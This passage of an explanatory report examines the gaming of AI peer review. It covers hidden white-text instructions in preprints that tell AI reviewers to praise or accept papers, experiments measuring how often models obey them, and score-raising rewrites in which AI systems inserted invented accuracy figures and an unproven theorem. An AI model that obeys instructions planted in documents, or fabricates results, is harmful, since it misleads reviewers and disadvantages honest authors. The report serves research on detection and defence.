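Even independent scores may not expose gaming. In the study by Powers and colleagues, the human readers usually agreed to within a point, so an essay that e-rater overrated by three points stood out. An inflated AI score stands out much less in peer review, where there is no answer key and reviewers often disagree.

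Gaming is also harder to detect when there are few manuscripts. ETS trained its detector on tens of thousands of BABEL essays and checked it on hundreds of thousands of real ones, many of which answered the same questions. A specialist journal has far fewer manuscripts to train a detector on, and each is about something different. This variety also hinders gaming, because no memorised paragraph would suit both the flood paper and a study of skin cancer. However, authors don't need a template, because they can test a draft on a chatbot as often as they like, whereas an examinee has one supervised attempt.

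Authors have more to lose if someone catches them. A published paper stays public under their names, and colleagues who try to build on it may discover its flaws. This risk should deter outright cheating more than it deters flattering wording, which is hard to distinguish from good writing. It also does little to discourage attempts at journals that keep rejected manuscripts confidential, because an author whose gaming fails can submit the paper elsewhere.

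## Do hidden instructions to the AI reviewer work?

Some authors have put text in their papers, hidden from human readers, that tells an AI reviewer what to write. In tests, such instructions made some models recommend nearly every paper, while other models mostly ignored them. Nobody seems to have shown that they changed a real decision on a paper.

### What turned up in July 2025

The first cases came from arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, most of them in computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. The instructions were in white text or extremely small letters.

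A few days later, Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning any faults. Three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three listed specific strengths to praise and supplied trivial weaknesses to mention, presumably so that the review would look balanced.

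Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but the count of 18 is only a lower limit. A search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently, and authors could hide an instruction in the file they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Lin's 18 cases may simply come from authors who were careless. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an article by the computer scientist Nil Mamano, points out that arXiv lets anyone download a paper's source files and keeps every earlier version. Some authors had deleted the hidden text from later versions, but it was still available in the earlier ones.

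A KAIST professor who co-authored one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and announced the paper's withdrawal from ICML 2025. The university said it had not known about the practice, did not tolerate it and would write guidelines on AI use.

### Was it a trap for lazy reviewers?

A Waseda professor defended the hidden text in another paper as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to evaluate papers with AI, so on this view the text affects only people who break the rules. An anonymous author whom Mamano interviewed compared it to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" to catch a colleague who steals it. This author's earlier paper had been rejected although two reviewers leaned towards acceptance, and the author was fairly sure that a chatbot had written the third review. The third reviewer ignored follow-up questions, and the editors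 did not bring in a replacement.

Hot sauce is a poor comparison, even if the grievance is fair, because it punishes the thief, while an order to praise the paper rewards the person who set the trap. The order also doesn't expose the reviewer, because a favourable review looks much the same whether a model followed an order or a person liked the paper. It harms other authors, who are competing for a limited number of places. Lin argues that a genuine trap would give the author no advantage, for example by telling the model to review a different paper. Mamano's author hadn't considered a neutral instruction and later said they would use one, but worried that a reviewer would notice it and work around it.

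ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares hidden instructions to bribery. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe commits misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it.

Lin thinks authors' motives for hiding instructions probably ranged from naive copying to deliberate manipulation. Many of the instructions were identical, and Mamano's author got the idea from a post on X.

### Why a model may follow the text

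When a reviewer gives a chatbot a PDF, software commonly extracts the text first and discards its colour and size, so white text on a white page reaches the model like any other text. The model receives the reviewer's request and the paper as one stream and has to work out from the text which parts are the reviewer's request. Its training has also made it very responsive to instructions. Developers train models to prioritise the user's request over commands inside a document, but this learned tendency can fail.

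Chatbots were vulnerable to hidden text before researchers used it in peer review. According to Lin, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed in March 2023 that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information.

### How well does it work in tests?

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026), a simulation published in *JAMA Network Open*, tested Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on four versions of one urology paper. One version was a control, and the others had flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Each model reviewed each version 30 times under each set of conditions. When given a neutral request, the models never recommended acceptance without hidden text, but did so nearly every time with it. The hidden text also reduced the share of reviews that identified all the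 flaws from 18.9% to 8.5%.

Asking for a strict review gave little protection. Two of the models still recommended acceptance every time, and GPT-4o mini recommended minor revisions for every version. But all three models are small and now old, and the 30 repetitions show that they reacted consistently to this paper, not that they would react the same way to others.

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 180 papers and preprints about heart disease and critical care. In mid-2025, they asked each model to accept or reject every manuscript, then asked again after adding hidden text that argued for the opposite decision. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 tests (84.4%). DeepSeek-V3 changed its recommendation every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.8% of the time, GPT-4 82.8% and Claude Opus 4 57.2%.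 Claude also detected the hidden text in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them.

This overall figure is a poor measure of what authors could gain, because the models had initially accepted 643 of the 720 and so most of the hidden text argued for rejection. The hidden text argued for acceptance in only 77 tests, and the recommendation changed in 58 of them (75%). Some of these recommendations might have changed anyway, since a model that accepts most papers may well accept a paper on the second try after rejecting it on the first. The researchers did not check this by repeating the reviews without hidden text.

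Tomazini and colleagues also tried telling the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript. They conclude that this did not meaningfully help, since 76.8% of recommendations still changed. However, their published counts show a clearer benefit in the 77 tests where the hidden text pushed towards acceptance. Changes in those tests fell from 58 to 31, and for Claude they fell from 15 to 3 out of 32. DeepSeek reported the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts, but its recommendation still changed in 99.4%.

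Instructions like those in the 2025 preprints had little effect in two other tests. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) added one to 1,441 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and had GPT-5-mini review them. The average score rose by only 0.35 points out of 10, and the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews hardly changed. *Publish to Perish* (Collu and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4o five times on two rejected ICLR papers and found no clear effect. GPT-4o still mentioned weaknesses when the hidden text was present, and it had rated the papers very highly even without it, so the scores had little room to rise.

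More specific instructions worked better. When Zhu and colleagues demanded a perfect score, GPT-5-mini gave one in 30% of cases, though it never did otherwise. The older GPT-4o-mini gave one in nearly 57%. An instruction to list only one weakness worked in 30% of cases on the newer model and up to 81% on the older one.

The effect of hidden text may also depend on what the reviewer asks the AI to do. In an informal test by Lin, hidden text had no effect when the AI was explicitly asked for criticism. Choi still asked for a recommendation in the strict request, which may be why it gave so little protection. If a reviewer asks only for possible errors, there is no recommendation for the hidden text to change, although it might still shorten the list of errors.

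### Newer models differ widely

The broadest comparison suggests that the choice of model now matters more than the model's age. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a short hidden instruction to be positive. People saw harmless text, such as copyright information, where software read the instruction. The table covers papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, and gives the share that rose to 8 or more with it.

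| Model (release date) | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |

GPT-5.4 scores papers strictly, so reaching 8 often required a large jump. But its scores rose by any amount for only 7% to 13% of these papers, which suggests that it does resist the hidden instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest model in the test and among the easiest to manipulate. Changing the wording of the instruction also changed the results greatly on Gemini 3 Flash, so a model that withstands one instruction may not withstand another.

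Hidden text also affects systems built specifically for reviewing. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) added hidden text to 50 rejected papers and found that it strongly influenced all four systems tested. The team's own system, which runs on a Claude model, detected the text in eight papers and mostly treated it as a serious ethical violation. Its average score rose by only 0.26 points, but the changes varied widely from paper to paper, so the small average change does not mean that the text had no effect. The team thinks it helped that the model received each page as an image as well as text, because the hidden words were missing from the image.

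None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which reviewers could use by late 2026. The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that some current models resist simple hidden instructions well, but given Gemini's record, others may not.

### Has it changed a decision?

The closest evidence from a real conference comes from ICML 2025, where a preliminary investigation found hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers. The organisers had learned of the problem only after making their decisions. ICML reported the papers to its oversight committee and board but did not reject them, because the meeting was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel.

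Papers with hidden instructions were accepted, but this doesn't show that the instructions helped. ICML had banned reviewers from using language models to produce reviews that year, and it did not say whether anyone had used one on these papers. Some papers would have been accepted anyway. To change a decision, the instruction has to reach a model that follows it, the reviewer has to submit the inflated review, and that review has to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

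A rough calculation shows how much depends on the model. If *a* is the share of reviews that AI writes, *s* the chance that the model follows the instruction and *n* the number of reviewers, then:

chance of at least one manipulated review = 1 − (1 − a × s)ⁿ

Pangram estimated that AI wrote 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, where each paper had about four reviews. If every reviewer who used AI chose a model that follows the hidden instruction about two thirds of the time, as Gemini 3 Flash did, a paper would have a 45% chance of getting at least one manipulated review. With a model that follows it 2% of the time, the chance would be under 2%. The calculation assumes that reviewers act independently and that the organisers don't remove the text first. It also doesn't cover whether the paper is accepted, since an area chair might well distrust one glowing review beside three critical ones.

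ICLR's public records would allow a better test. Researchers could look for submissions with hidden instructions and compare their AI-written reviews with the human reviews of the same papers. An unusually large gap would suggest that the instructions had worked, and the area chairs' explanations might show whether this affected the decisions.

### Rules and detection

ICML's statement of July 2025 calls hidden instructions scientific misconduct if they are meant to obtain a favourable review, and Li, Xiong and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 formally classed them as research misconduct. ICML's rules for 2026, *Peer-review Ethics*, let organisers desk-reject every submission by any author of an offending paper, even if that author did not know about the hidden text. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, urge heads of research groups to check the papers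 that carry their names. Such a rule could punish innocent co-authors. In Mamano's example, one author added the text without consulting the others, who could have lost unrelated papers.

ICML does not penalise hidden text that only tries to detect AI use by reviewers. It therefore accepts the defence that a hidden instruction was a trap for reviewers who use AI, unless the instruction tells the AI to praise the paper.

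Outside these conferences, there is less agreement on what to call the practice. Lin first described it as a new form of research misconduct, but the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026 calls it a questionable research practice, which is a milder category. The milder label can be used without assuming that every author intended to deceive, and official definitions often reserve "misconduct" for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. In late 2025, Zhu and colleagues noted that many conferences and publishers still had no explicit rule against the practice. According to Mamano, the conference that desk-rejected the anonymous author's paper for "scientific misconduct" had none either.

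Hidden instructions are the easiest form of gaming to catch, because the evidence is in the file. Lin describes a check that compares the text extracted from a PDF with the text recognised in an image of the page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are probably invisible to readers. The same check should expose the disguised instruction in the experiment by Li, Xiong and colleagues, since the image would show copyright information where the extracted text contained the instruction. An instruction also has to be clear enough for a model to follow, which usually makes its purpose obvious to anyone who finds it.

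When a submission contains hidden text, someone still has to establish who put it there, because conference organisers have begun hiding text in submissions themselves to catch reviewers who use AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that NeurIPS had to tell reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. Comparing the file with the author's original upload would show whether the author added the hidden text, but it cannot identify an author who has reworded the visible text to please a chatbot.

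## Can authors raise an AI reviewer's score by rewriting alone?

Authors can get a higher score from an AI reviewer by rewording the visible text of a paper, without hiding anything in the file or running a new experiment. In three sets of tests from 2026, the average gain ranged from a few tenths of a point to a little over one point on a 10-point scale. The tests don't clearly show how much of that gain was undeserved, because none of the researchers asked expert reviewers to score the papers before and after rewriting. There is also little direct evidence of how many authors already do this.

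### When does rewriting become gaming?

An author who games an AI reviewer wants a higher score for a paper that experts would think no better than before. Li and colleagues define this aim formally. Let *x* be the original paper and *x′* the rewritten one, *f* the AI reviewer's score, and *V* the merit that a consensus of responsible experts would see in the paper. The author looks for the version that will:

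maximise f(x′), while keeping |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε

Here *ε* is a tolerance for the ordinary noise in expert judgement. The new version must also read like normal scientific prose, so that nobody flags it as odd.

The definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can observe *V* directly. Human reviewers also disagree so often that a tolerance wide enough to cover their disagreement would allow rewrites that made a paper noticeably better or worse. Researchers have instead restricted which parts of a paper may change and assumed that its merit stays the same.

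### Three experiments

Li and colleagues changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text of a typical conference paper. In each round, a language model wrote four new abstracts, the AI reviewer scored the paper several times with each, and the highest-scoring abstract became the starting point for the next round. After five rounds, the researchers compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the rewritten one. They tried rewrites that preserved the meaning, rewrites based only on a summary of the paper, and rewrites that exaggerated the contribution. The main test used 80 rejected papers, 40 from ICLR 2025 and 40 AI-generated ones from Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI.

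About 38% of the papers scored significantly higher with whichever of the three kinds of rewriting worked best for them. These papers gained an average of 1.31 points when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and 0.88 when GPT-5.4 Mini was. Chance is unlikely to explain the 38%, since three attempts at a 5% significance threshold would produce false successes for at most 15% of papers. More than 60% of papers gained at least something, but that figure means little, because even if the abstract made no difference, the best of three new averages could beat the original's average up to three times in four.

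The method worked less well on 20 medical papers published or forthcoming in *Nature Communications*. Rewriting from a summary raised the score significantly for four papers with Gemini 3 Flash and for only one with GPT-5.4 Mini, the number expected by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the abstract mattered less because these papers were about twice as long.

Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a whole paper and an AI review of it, asked for a better version, and had the AI reviewer score the result. They did this for 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers under 24 conditions, which combined four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. A single automatic rewrite raised the score by an average of 0.45 points and cost about 25 cents.

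The largest gains came from repeated revision of nearly the whole text. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500 recent preprints and divided each into three zones. Their system could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results but had to preserve the facts, and it could not change the data, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, it read three AI reviews, identified recurring complaints and praise, edited the paper in response, and kept the new version only if the reviews became more favourable.

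The average score rose by 1.21 points across three reviewing models, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. That share was highest for the older Claude Sonnet 4, at 87.0%, compared with 79.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4% for GPT-5-mini.

The headline figures from the three experiments are easy to misread side by side, because Li and colleagues averaged their gains over successes only.

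| Experiment | Text rewritten | Papers | Mean gain out of 10 | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Abstract, five rounds | 80 | 0.88 and 1.31 | The roughly 38% of papers with a significant gain |
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper, once | 60 | 0.45 | All papers |
| Yang and colleagues | Everything except the evidence, up to eight rounds | Over 500 | 1.21 | All papers |

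If the papers without a significant gain stayed level on average, the average gain across all 80 papers in the first row would be about 0.3 to 0.5 points. That is close to what Yang and colleagues found when they tried simpler methods on a subset of their papers. Rewriting only the abstract raised scores by 0.27 points with one Claude model and 0.46 with the other, and rewriting the whole paper once raised them by 0.25 and 0.33. The experiments therefore agree fairly well. A quick rewrite adds roughly a third of a point, and repeated revision guided by the AI's own feedback adds about a point.

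Authors rarely know which model a reviewer will use, so the gains that carry over to other models matter more in practice. In Li's experiment, the success rate generally fell when the scores came from a different model or were produced under different review instructions. The rewrites that still succeeded gained about as much as before, partly because only gains large enough to pass a significance test counted as successes. Yang and colleagues' transfer test is more informative because it averages over all papers. The mean gain was 1.42 points when the same model guided the revision and reviewed the paper, and 0.88 when the models differed. The gain varied a lot between pairs of models. Papers revised for GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them.

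If one of four conference reviewers copied an AI score unchanged and the other three read the paper themselves, a gain of 0.88 points would raise the paper's average by only 0.22. That could matter for a borderline paper, but not for most others. The full gain would count only if a conference or journal used an AI score alone to decide something, such as which submissions go to human reviewers.

All these reviewing models are also older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026. None of the experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, whose scores may be harder to raise by rewriting.

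### Does a clearer paper deserve a higher score?

One objection is that the rewritten papers were better. Reviewers are supposed to assess presentation, and a reader may rightly think more of a paper that is easier to understand. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make a manuscript more readable, but they reply that their rewrites added no experiments and were aimed at the AI reviewer's preferences, and that no human checked the result.

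They inspected five papers that gained at least a point and found that most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But the rewrite of one paper added a new section with invented accuracy figures, and the rewrite of another added a theorem without a proof. An author who submitted such a paper would be committing fabrication, whether or not they had noticed the additions. Wording therefore can't account for all of the 0.45-point gain.

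Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that better writing was not the main cause of the higher scores. First, the AI reviewers raised their scores for soundness and contribution more than their scores for presentation. A new abstract cannot make an experiment sounder, and the reviewer was given the rest of the paper both times. This is a good argument, although a clear abstract might help a reviewer notice evidence that was already in the paper.

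The second piece of evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues measured fluency by how well an old language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict each word of the abstract. Abstracts rewritten from a summary were slightly less predictable than the originals, and the other two kinds were about as predictable as the originals. But predictable prose is not necessarily clear, because a precise technical term may be harder to predict than a vague one and still help the reader.

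An example from Yang and colleagues shows how wording can change an AI reviewer's verdict on the evidence. The paper proposed a measure of how well a method preserves the structure of complex data when simplifying it, and tested the measure on two datasets. The AI reviewer gave the paper a 3 and criticized it for using too few datasets. The rewritten version called the two datasets "complementary data regimes" and described the work as "the first" of its kind. The new review repeated both descriptions, listing the "complementary data regimes" as a strength, and softened the earlier criticism. It raised the score to 6.

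Some changes in this example went beyond wording. The reviewer had also criticized the paper for lacking an analysis of computing cost, and the rewriting system added one to the discussion. If that analysis was correct, the reviewer was right to drop the complaint. The system also added an explanation of why the researchers had not compared their measure with certain alternatives. A human reviewer might accept such an explanation, but the system wrote it after seeing the criticism, and the researchers may never have considered the comparison.

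Across all the papers, edits that changed how a reader would interpret the work succeeded more often than polishing. Rounds that repositioned the paper relative to earlier research produced a new best version 49.3% of the time, compared with 27.8% for rounds that polished sentences. The system chose its edits in response to feedback, so these rates are not a fair comparison of the techniques. But they are consistent with the idea that most of the score gains came from something other than clearer writing.

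In the reviews, praise also increased more consistently than criticism softened. Praise increased in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism became harsher in 31.6%. In about one in six of the rounds that raised the score, the review described the paper's faults more severely than before, which the score alone would not show.

Random variation cannot explain the gains. When the same model reviewed the same paper three times, its scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points. Keeping the best of eight noisy averages could add at most about a quarter of a point, far less than the 1.21-point gain. This shows that the rewriting changed the scores, but not whether the higher scores were fair.

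### Did human experts agree that merit was unchanged?

No experiment has confirmed that authors can raise an AI reviewer's score by rewriting alone. Li and colleagues assumed that a new abstract doesn't change a paper's merit. That is doubtful for the version that exaggerates the contribution, because an expert who noticed the exaggeration would probably think less of the paper.

Yang and colleagues asked three annotators to judge whether the two versions in each of 30 pairs had the same contribution, methods, experimental setup, results and main claims. The annotators did not know which version was the original. Only 20 pairs met the researchers' own threshold for having the same content. On average, the annotators rated preservation of the experimental setup at 1.93 out of 2, but preservation of the main claims at just 0.97, which means partly different.

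Yang and colleagues read this as support for their view that the scientific content had not changed. It supports that view for the experiments, but a paper's claims are also part of its content, and a reviewer can reasonably score a paper differently if its claims change. The annotators judged only whether the versions matched, so their ratings do not show which version experts would have preferred.

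Yang and colleagues also ran a second revision system, not designed to game the reviewer, for the same number of rounds. It made a fixed set of common improvements, such as clearer lists of contributions and a fuller discussion. On the two Claude models, its papers gained 0.90 and 0.55 points, compared with 1.53 and 1.02 for the gaming system on the same papers. An author who only wanted to present a paper better could therefore have got more than half of the gain.

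Part of the extra score was probably a fair response to better presentation and part was not, but the proportions are unknown. To separate them, researchers would need to have independent experts score the two versions, with each expert seeing only one, and compare the change in the experts' scores with the change in the AI's.

### Caution that AI reviewers reward

The closest thing to such a comparison is a study of single paragraphs, in which human readers and AI reviewers reacted in opposite ways. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They call a change defensive when it narrows or questions a claim without support in the material the model was given. For example, one model changed the claim that a network "has better stability properties" to a statement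 that the researchers do not claim this.

Plain requests to polish a paragraph produced almost no defensive writing. Requests to make it withstand peer review produced a lot, especially from recent GPT models, and requests to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most. GPT-6 Astra added the most unsupported qualifications and was the only model that often withdrew the researchers' claims altogether after a single request.

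Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scored the paragraphs. Versions revised to address reviewers' concerns scored 0.69 to 1.29 points higher on a 10-point scale than versions the same model had only polished. When another model deleted only the qualifications, scores fell by an average of 0.82 points. Scores fell more when the deletions were longer, so some of the drop may come from lost content.

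Four doctoral students in computer science read polished and defensive versions of 20 paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra, without knowing where the texts came from. They found the defensive versions harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7) and thought the researchers sounded less certain, but they answered every question about the content correctly for both versions. Four readers are very few, and they rated ease of reading rather than scientific merit. Still, a conference that relied on AI scores would encourage prose that these readers found harder to read.

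The AI reviewers were partly right, however. Two other doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes withdrew a claim, and both considered 13 of these justified and only one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of the 60 they checked, both students called 36 redundant, 16 justified and three wrong. The AI reviewers saw only one paragraph at a time, so a qualification that would be redundant in the full paper might have looked helpful.

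The most valuable sentence in the flood paper would be one stating that the results do not establish accuracy on unfamiliar rivers. But if models add similar sentences to every paper, readers will learn to skip them.

These results seem to conflict with the other experiments, where exaggerated abstracts gained points and deleting words such as "modest" and "preliminary" helped Yang's system. Both could be true if AI reviewers favor papers that state their contribution boldly and are also explicit about the limits of what they have shown. In Baumann's experiment, the rewriting models added 78% more hedging words and 45% more emphasis words than they removed.

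Admitting a weakness may even influence what the reviewer criticises. A study by Ye and colleagues, cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, found that AI reviews repeat authors' stated limitations far more often than human reviews do. In Yang's example, half of the six original complaints were missing from the second review, and its two new faults had been planted in the discussion by the rewriting system. The flood researchers could try this by admitting that their images are low resolution and not mentioning the overlap.

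### Model-written prose and silence about AI

AI reviewers may also favour text that a language model wrote. LLM-REVal, a 2025 study cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, found that AI reviewers rate model-written papers higher than human-written ones. Li's results fit this finding. Human-written papers responded to plain rewriting more often than AI-generated ones, perhaps because the AI-generated papers already had some of the benefit. But the two groups came from different conferences and differed in many ways besides who wrote them. In real reviews, Sharma and colleagues traced most of this apparent favouritism to differences in the papers' quality.

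An author who uses AI-written prose to raise an AI reviewer's score risks a lower score from human reviewers. Sharma and colleagues found that human reviewers gave lower scores to weak papers with detectable AI text, though not to strong ones.

Authors may also gain from understating how much of the research an AI did. ICLR 2027 requires every submission to describe its use of AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* varied only this description in 150 of the submissions, from no AI use to a paper produced entirely by AI, and had six AI reviewers rate the versions.

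A statement disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research did not significantly change any of the six reviewers' ratings. Three reviewers gave lower ratings, by an average of about 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 10, when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the researchers' supervision. All six gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done everything, in one case by more than four points.

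A small penalty can get a paper rejected when many papers have similar scores. The researchers simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer chose the top 27.4% of submissions. They changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time to report the use of an AI agent. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than it would have been with a second review alone. The effect would presumably be smaller with several reviewers and an area chair.

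An author can avoid the penalty without lying outright. In most of the real statements the researchers read, authors wrote that AI had "assisted" or "helped", which could describe almost any share of the work. Nothing suggests that they chose these words with AI reviewers in mind. Whether such vagueness counts as gaming depends on the statement's purpose. The researchers argue that reviewers should judge the data and code, not who or what produced them, and on that view a vague statement only avoids an unfair penalty. But a reviewer who can't rerun the experiments may have good reason to want to know that an AI agent ran them.

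### Are authors already doing this?

Authors use AI to revise their papers. In the disclosure study's sample of 160 ICLR 2027 submissions, 61 reported using AI only for writing, literature searches and similar tasks, and another 37 reported AI help with the research itself, such as feedback on the framing or the experimental design. None reported avoiding AI. Official tools now give such feedback too, as Google's Paper Assistant Tool did at ICML 2026.

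This is evidence of widespread revision with AI, but not of gaming. Some ICML authors used the tool's comments to plan new experiments or fix serious gaps in their theory. If a flood researcher learns from an AI review that the test images overlap with the training images, and repeats the test on new rivers, the paper has improved and peer review should give it a higher score.

The line is harder to draw when only the text changes. Yang and colleagues point out that the same edit can explain a paper's place in its field fairly or overstate its novelty, depending on whether the new framing matches the science. One useful sign is how the author decides which changes to keep. An author who keeps only those that raise the score is optimising for the score, even if each edit looks innocent. An honest author sometimes makes a change that lowers it, such as moving the sentence about the overlapping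 images into the abstract. Yang's system would discard that change if it made the reviews less favourable.

Wang and colleagues say that manipulation of AI reviewers has been both observed in practice and reproduced in experiments. But the observed cases they cite are hidden instructions in public manuscripts, and the evidence on optimising a paper through repeated AI feedback comes from controlled studies. Outsiders would have trouble counting cases of such rewriting even if there were many, because it leaves no hidden text and an author can do it privately with any chatbot.

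Some authors may satisfy an AI reviewer's preferences by accident. An author who asks GPT-6 Astra to make a discussion section withstand peer review will probably get the kind of qualifications that raised scores in Liao's experiment, even if the author has never seen an AI review. Authors also have ordinary reasons for saying little about their use of AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites an estimate for early 2025 that journal papers with statistical signs of AI use outnumbered those that disclosed it by about 40 to one. Fear of human readers' disapproval, or neglect, could explain that gap.

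### What if many authors did it?

If most authors rewrote their papers for AI reviewers, scores would rise but the number of places would not, as in the example of the exam pass mark. The ranking could also change, because some papers would gain more than others. In Li's experiment, more than half of the papers that the AI had clearly rejected gained significantly, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Low-scoring papers have more room to rise, and some may have had an unlucky first set of reviews. Still, this pattern would make weak papers harder to tell from middling ones.

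Rewriting seems to raise scores only up to a point. When a paper had a concrete gap, such as using a single dataset, the scores in Yang's experiment levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, just below the accept side of the scale. These AI reviewers could therefore still recognise missing evidence to some extent, and rewriting alone would not turn most poor papers into clear accepts.

Papers might also become more alike. Baumann and colleagues converted the abstract and introduction of each paper into a vector, as they had done with reviews, and found that the average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting. Their warning of an "intellectual monoculture" goes further than the data, because papers can sound alike and still contain different ideas. OpenAI models did all the rewriting, whereas real authors use a wider mix of models. The paper also reports 6,903 comparisons,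 which is puzzling because 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs. A modest convergence in style is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Authors who can pay for more attempts would have some advantage. Li and colleagues increased the budget about 17-fold for one paper whose rating had been hard to raise with their standard method, and the rating rose by roughly another point after an earlier half-point gain. This is a single example. The standard method costs about $1 and takes five minutes per paper, so the larger budget would be around $17, which most research groups could afford. The bigger divide would probably be between authors who are willing to do this and those who think it improper or have never heard of it.

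Easy rewriting also weakens an author's incentive to do better research. Testing the flood network on unfamiliar rivers could take months and might show that the network doesn't work. Rewriting the abstract takes minutes, and the author can throw away any version that scores worse.

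## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

Reviewers who copy a chatbot's output into a review may leave a trace in the file. Conferences have used such traces to catch hundreds of reviewers, although they missed many more. Evidence for the other safeguards is thinner. Laboratory experiments support some defences against over-reliance, but the remedies for loss of skill are mostly proposals. Rewriting a paper to game an AI reviewer leaves no trace in the file, and no filter can distinguish it from honest revision.

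### Marked manuscripts

ICML 2026 enforced its ban on language models by hiding an instruction in the papers it sent to reviewers. The organisers instructed any language model to include two particular phrases in its review, drawn at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000. A reviewer who gave the paper to a chatbot and copied the answer would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

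*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. ICML deleted the reviews and dismissed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who have to review because they have submitted papers. ICML desk-rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

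The organisers very probably accused nobody by mistake. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban would contain both phrases by coincidence. A person also checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. But a match doesn't show how much of the review came from the model, and the organisers said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions.

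The marks missed most of the AI use. According to Kim and colleagues, the marks flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted using a model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of reviews and the other a share of people. ICML caught 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, and the survey excluded those 506. If 22.5% of the rest also used a model, that adds about 2,400 people, so ICML caught roughly one offender in six. Much of what it missed was probably minor, such as asking a chatbot to polish a paragraph without showing it the paper.

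The marks may also have deterred some reviewers, because the method was public for almost the whole review period. Under the permissive policy, the same test flagged about 2.9% of reviews, nearly twice the rate under the ban. However, many reviewers under the ban had asked for that policy, so they may already have been less inclined to use AI. Wang and colleagues warn that a defence does not necessarily deter anyone just because a conference adopts it.

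Enforcement also burdened other people. Area chairs had to look for replacement reviewers, and co-authors who may have done nothing wrong had their papers rejected. Of the 506 offenders, 108 escaped the heaviest penalty because they were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission.

The method also depends on models obeying hidden text, the same weakness that lets authors manipulate AI reviews. Shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the organisers' instruction more than 80% of the time. If developers teach models to ignore commands inside documents, reviews will be harder to manipulate, but the marks will stop working. Several respondents to the ICML survey already considered the marks obsolete.

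### The dispute at NeurIPS

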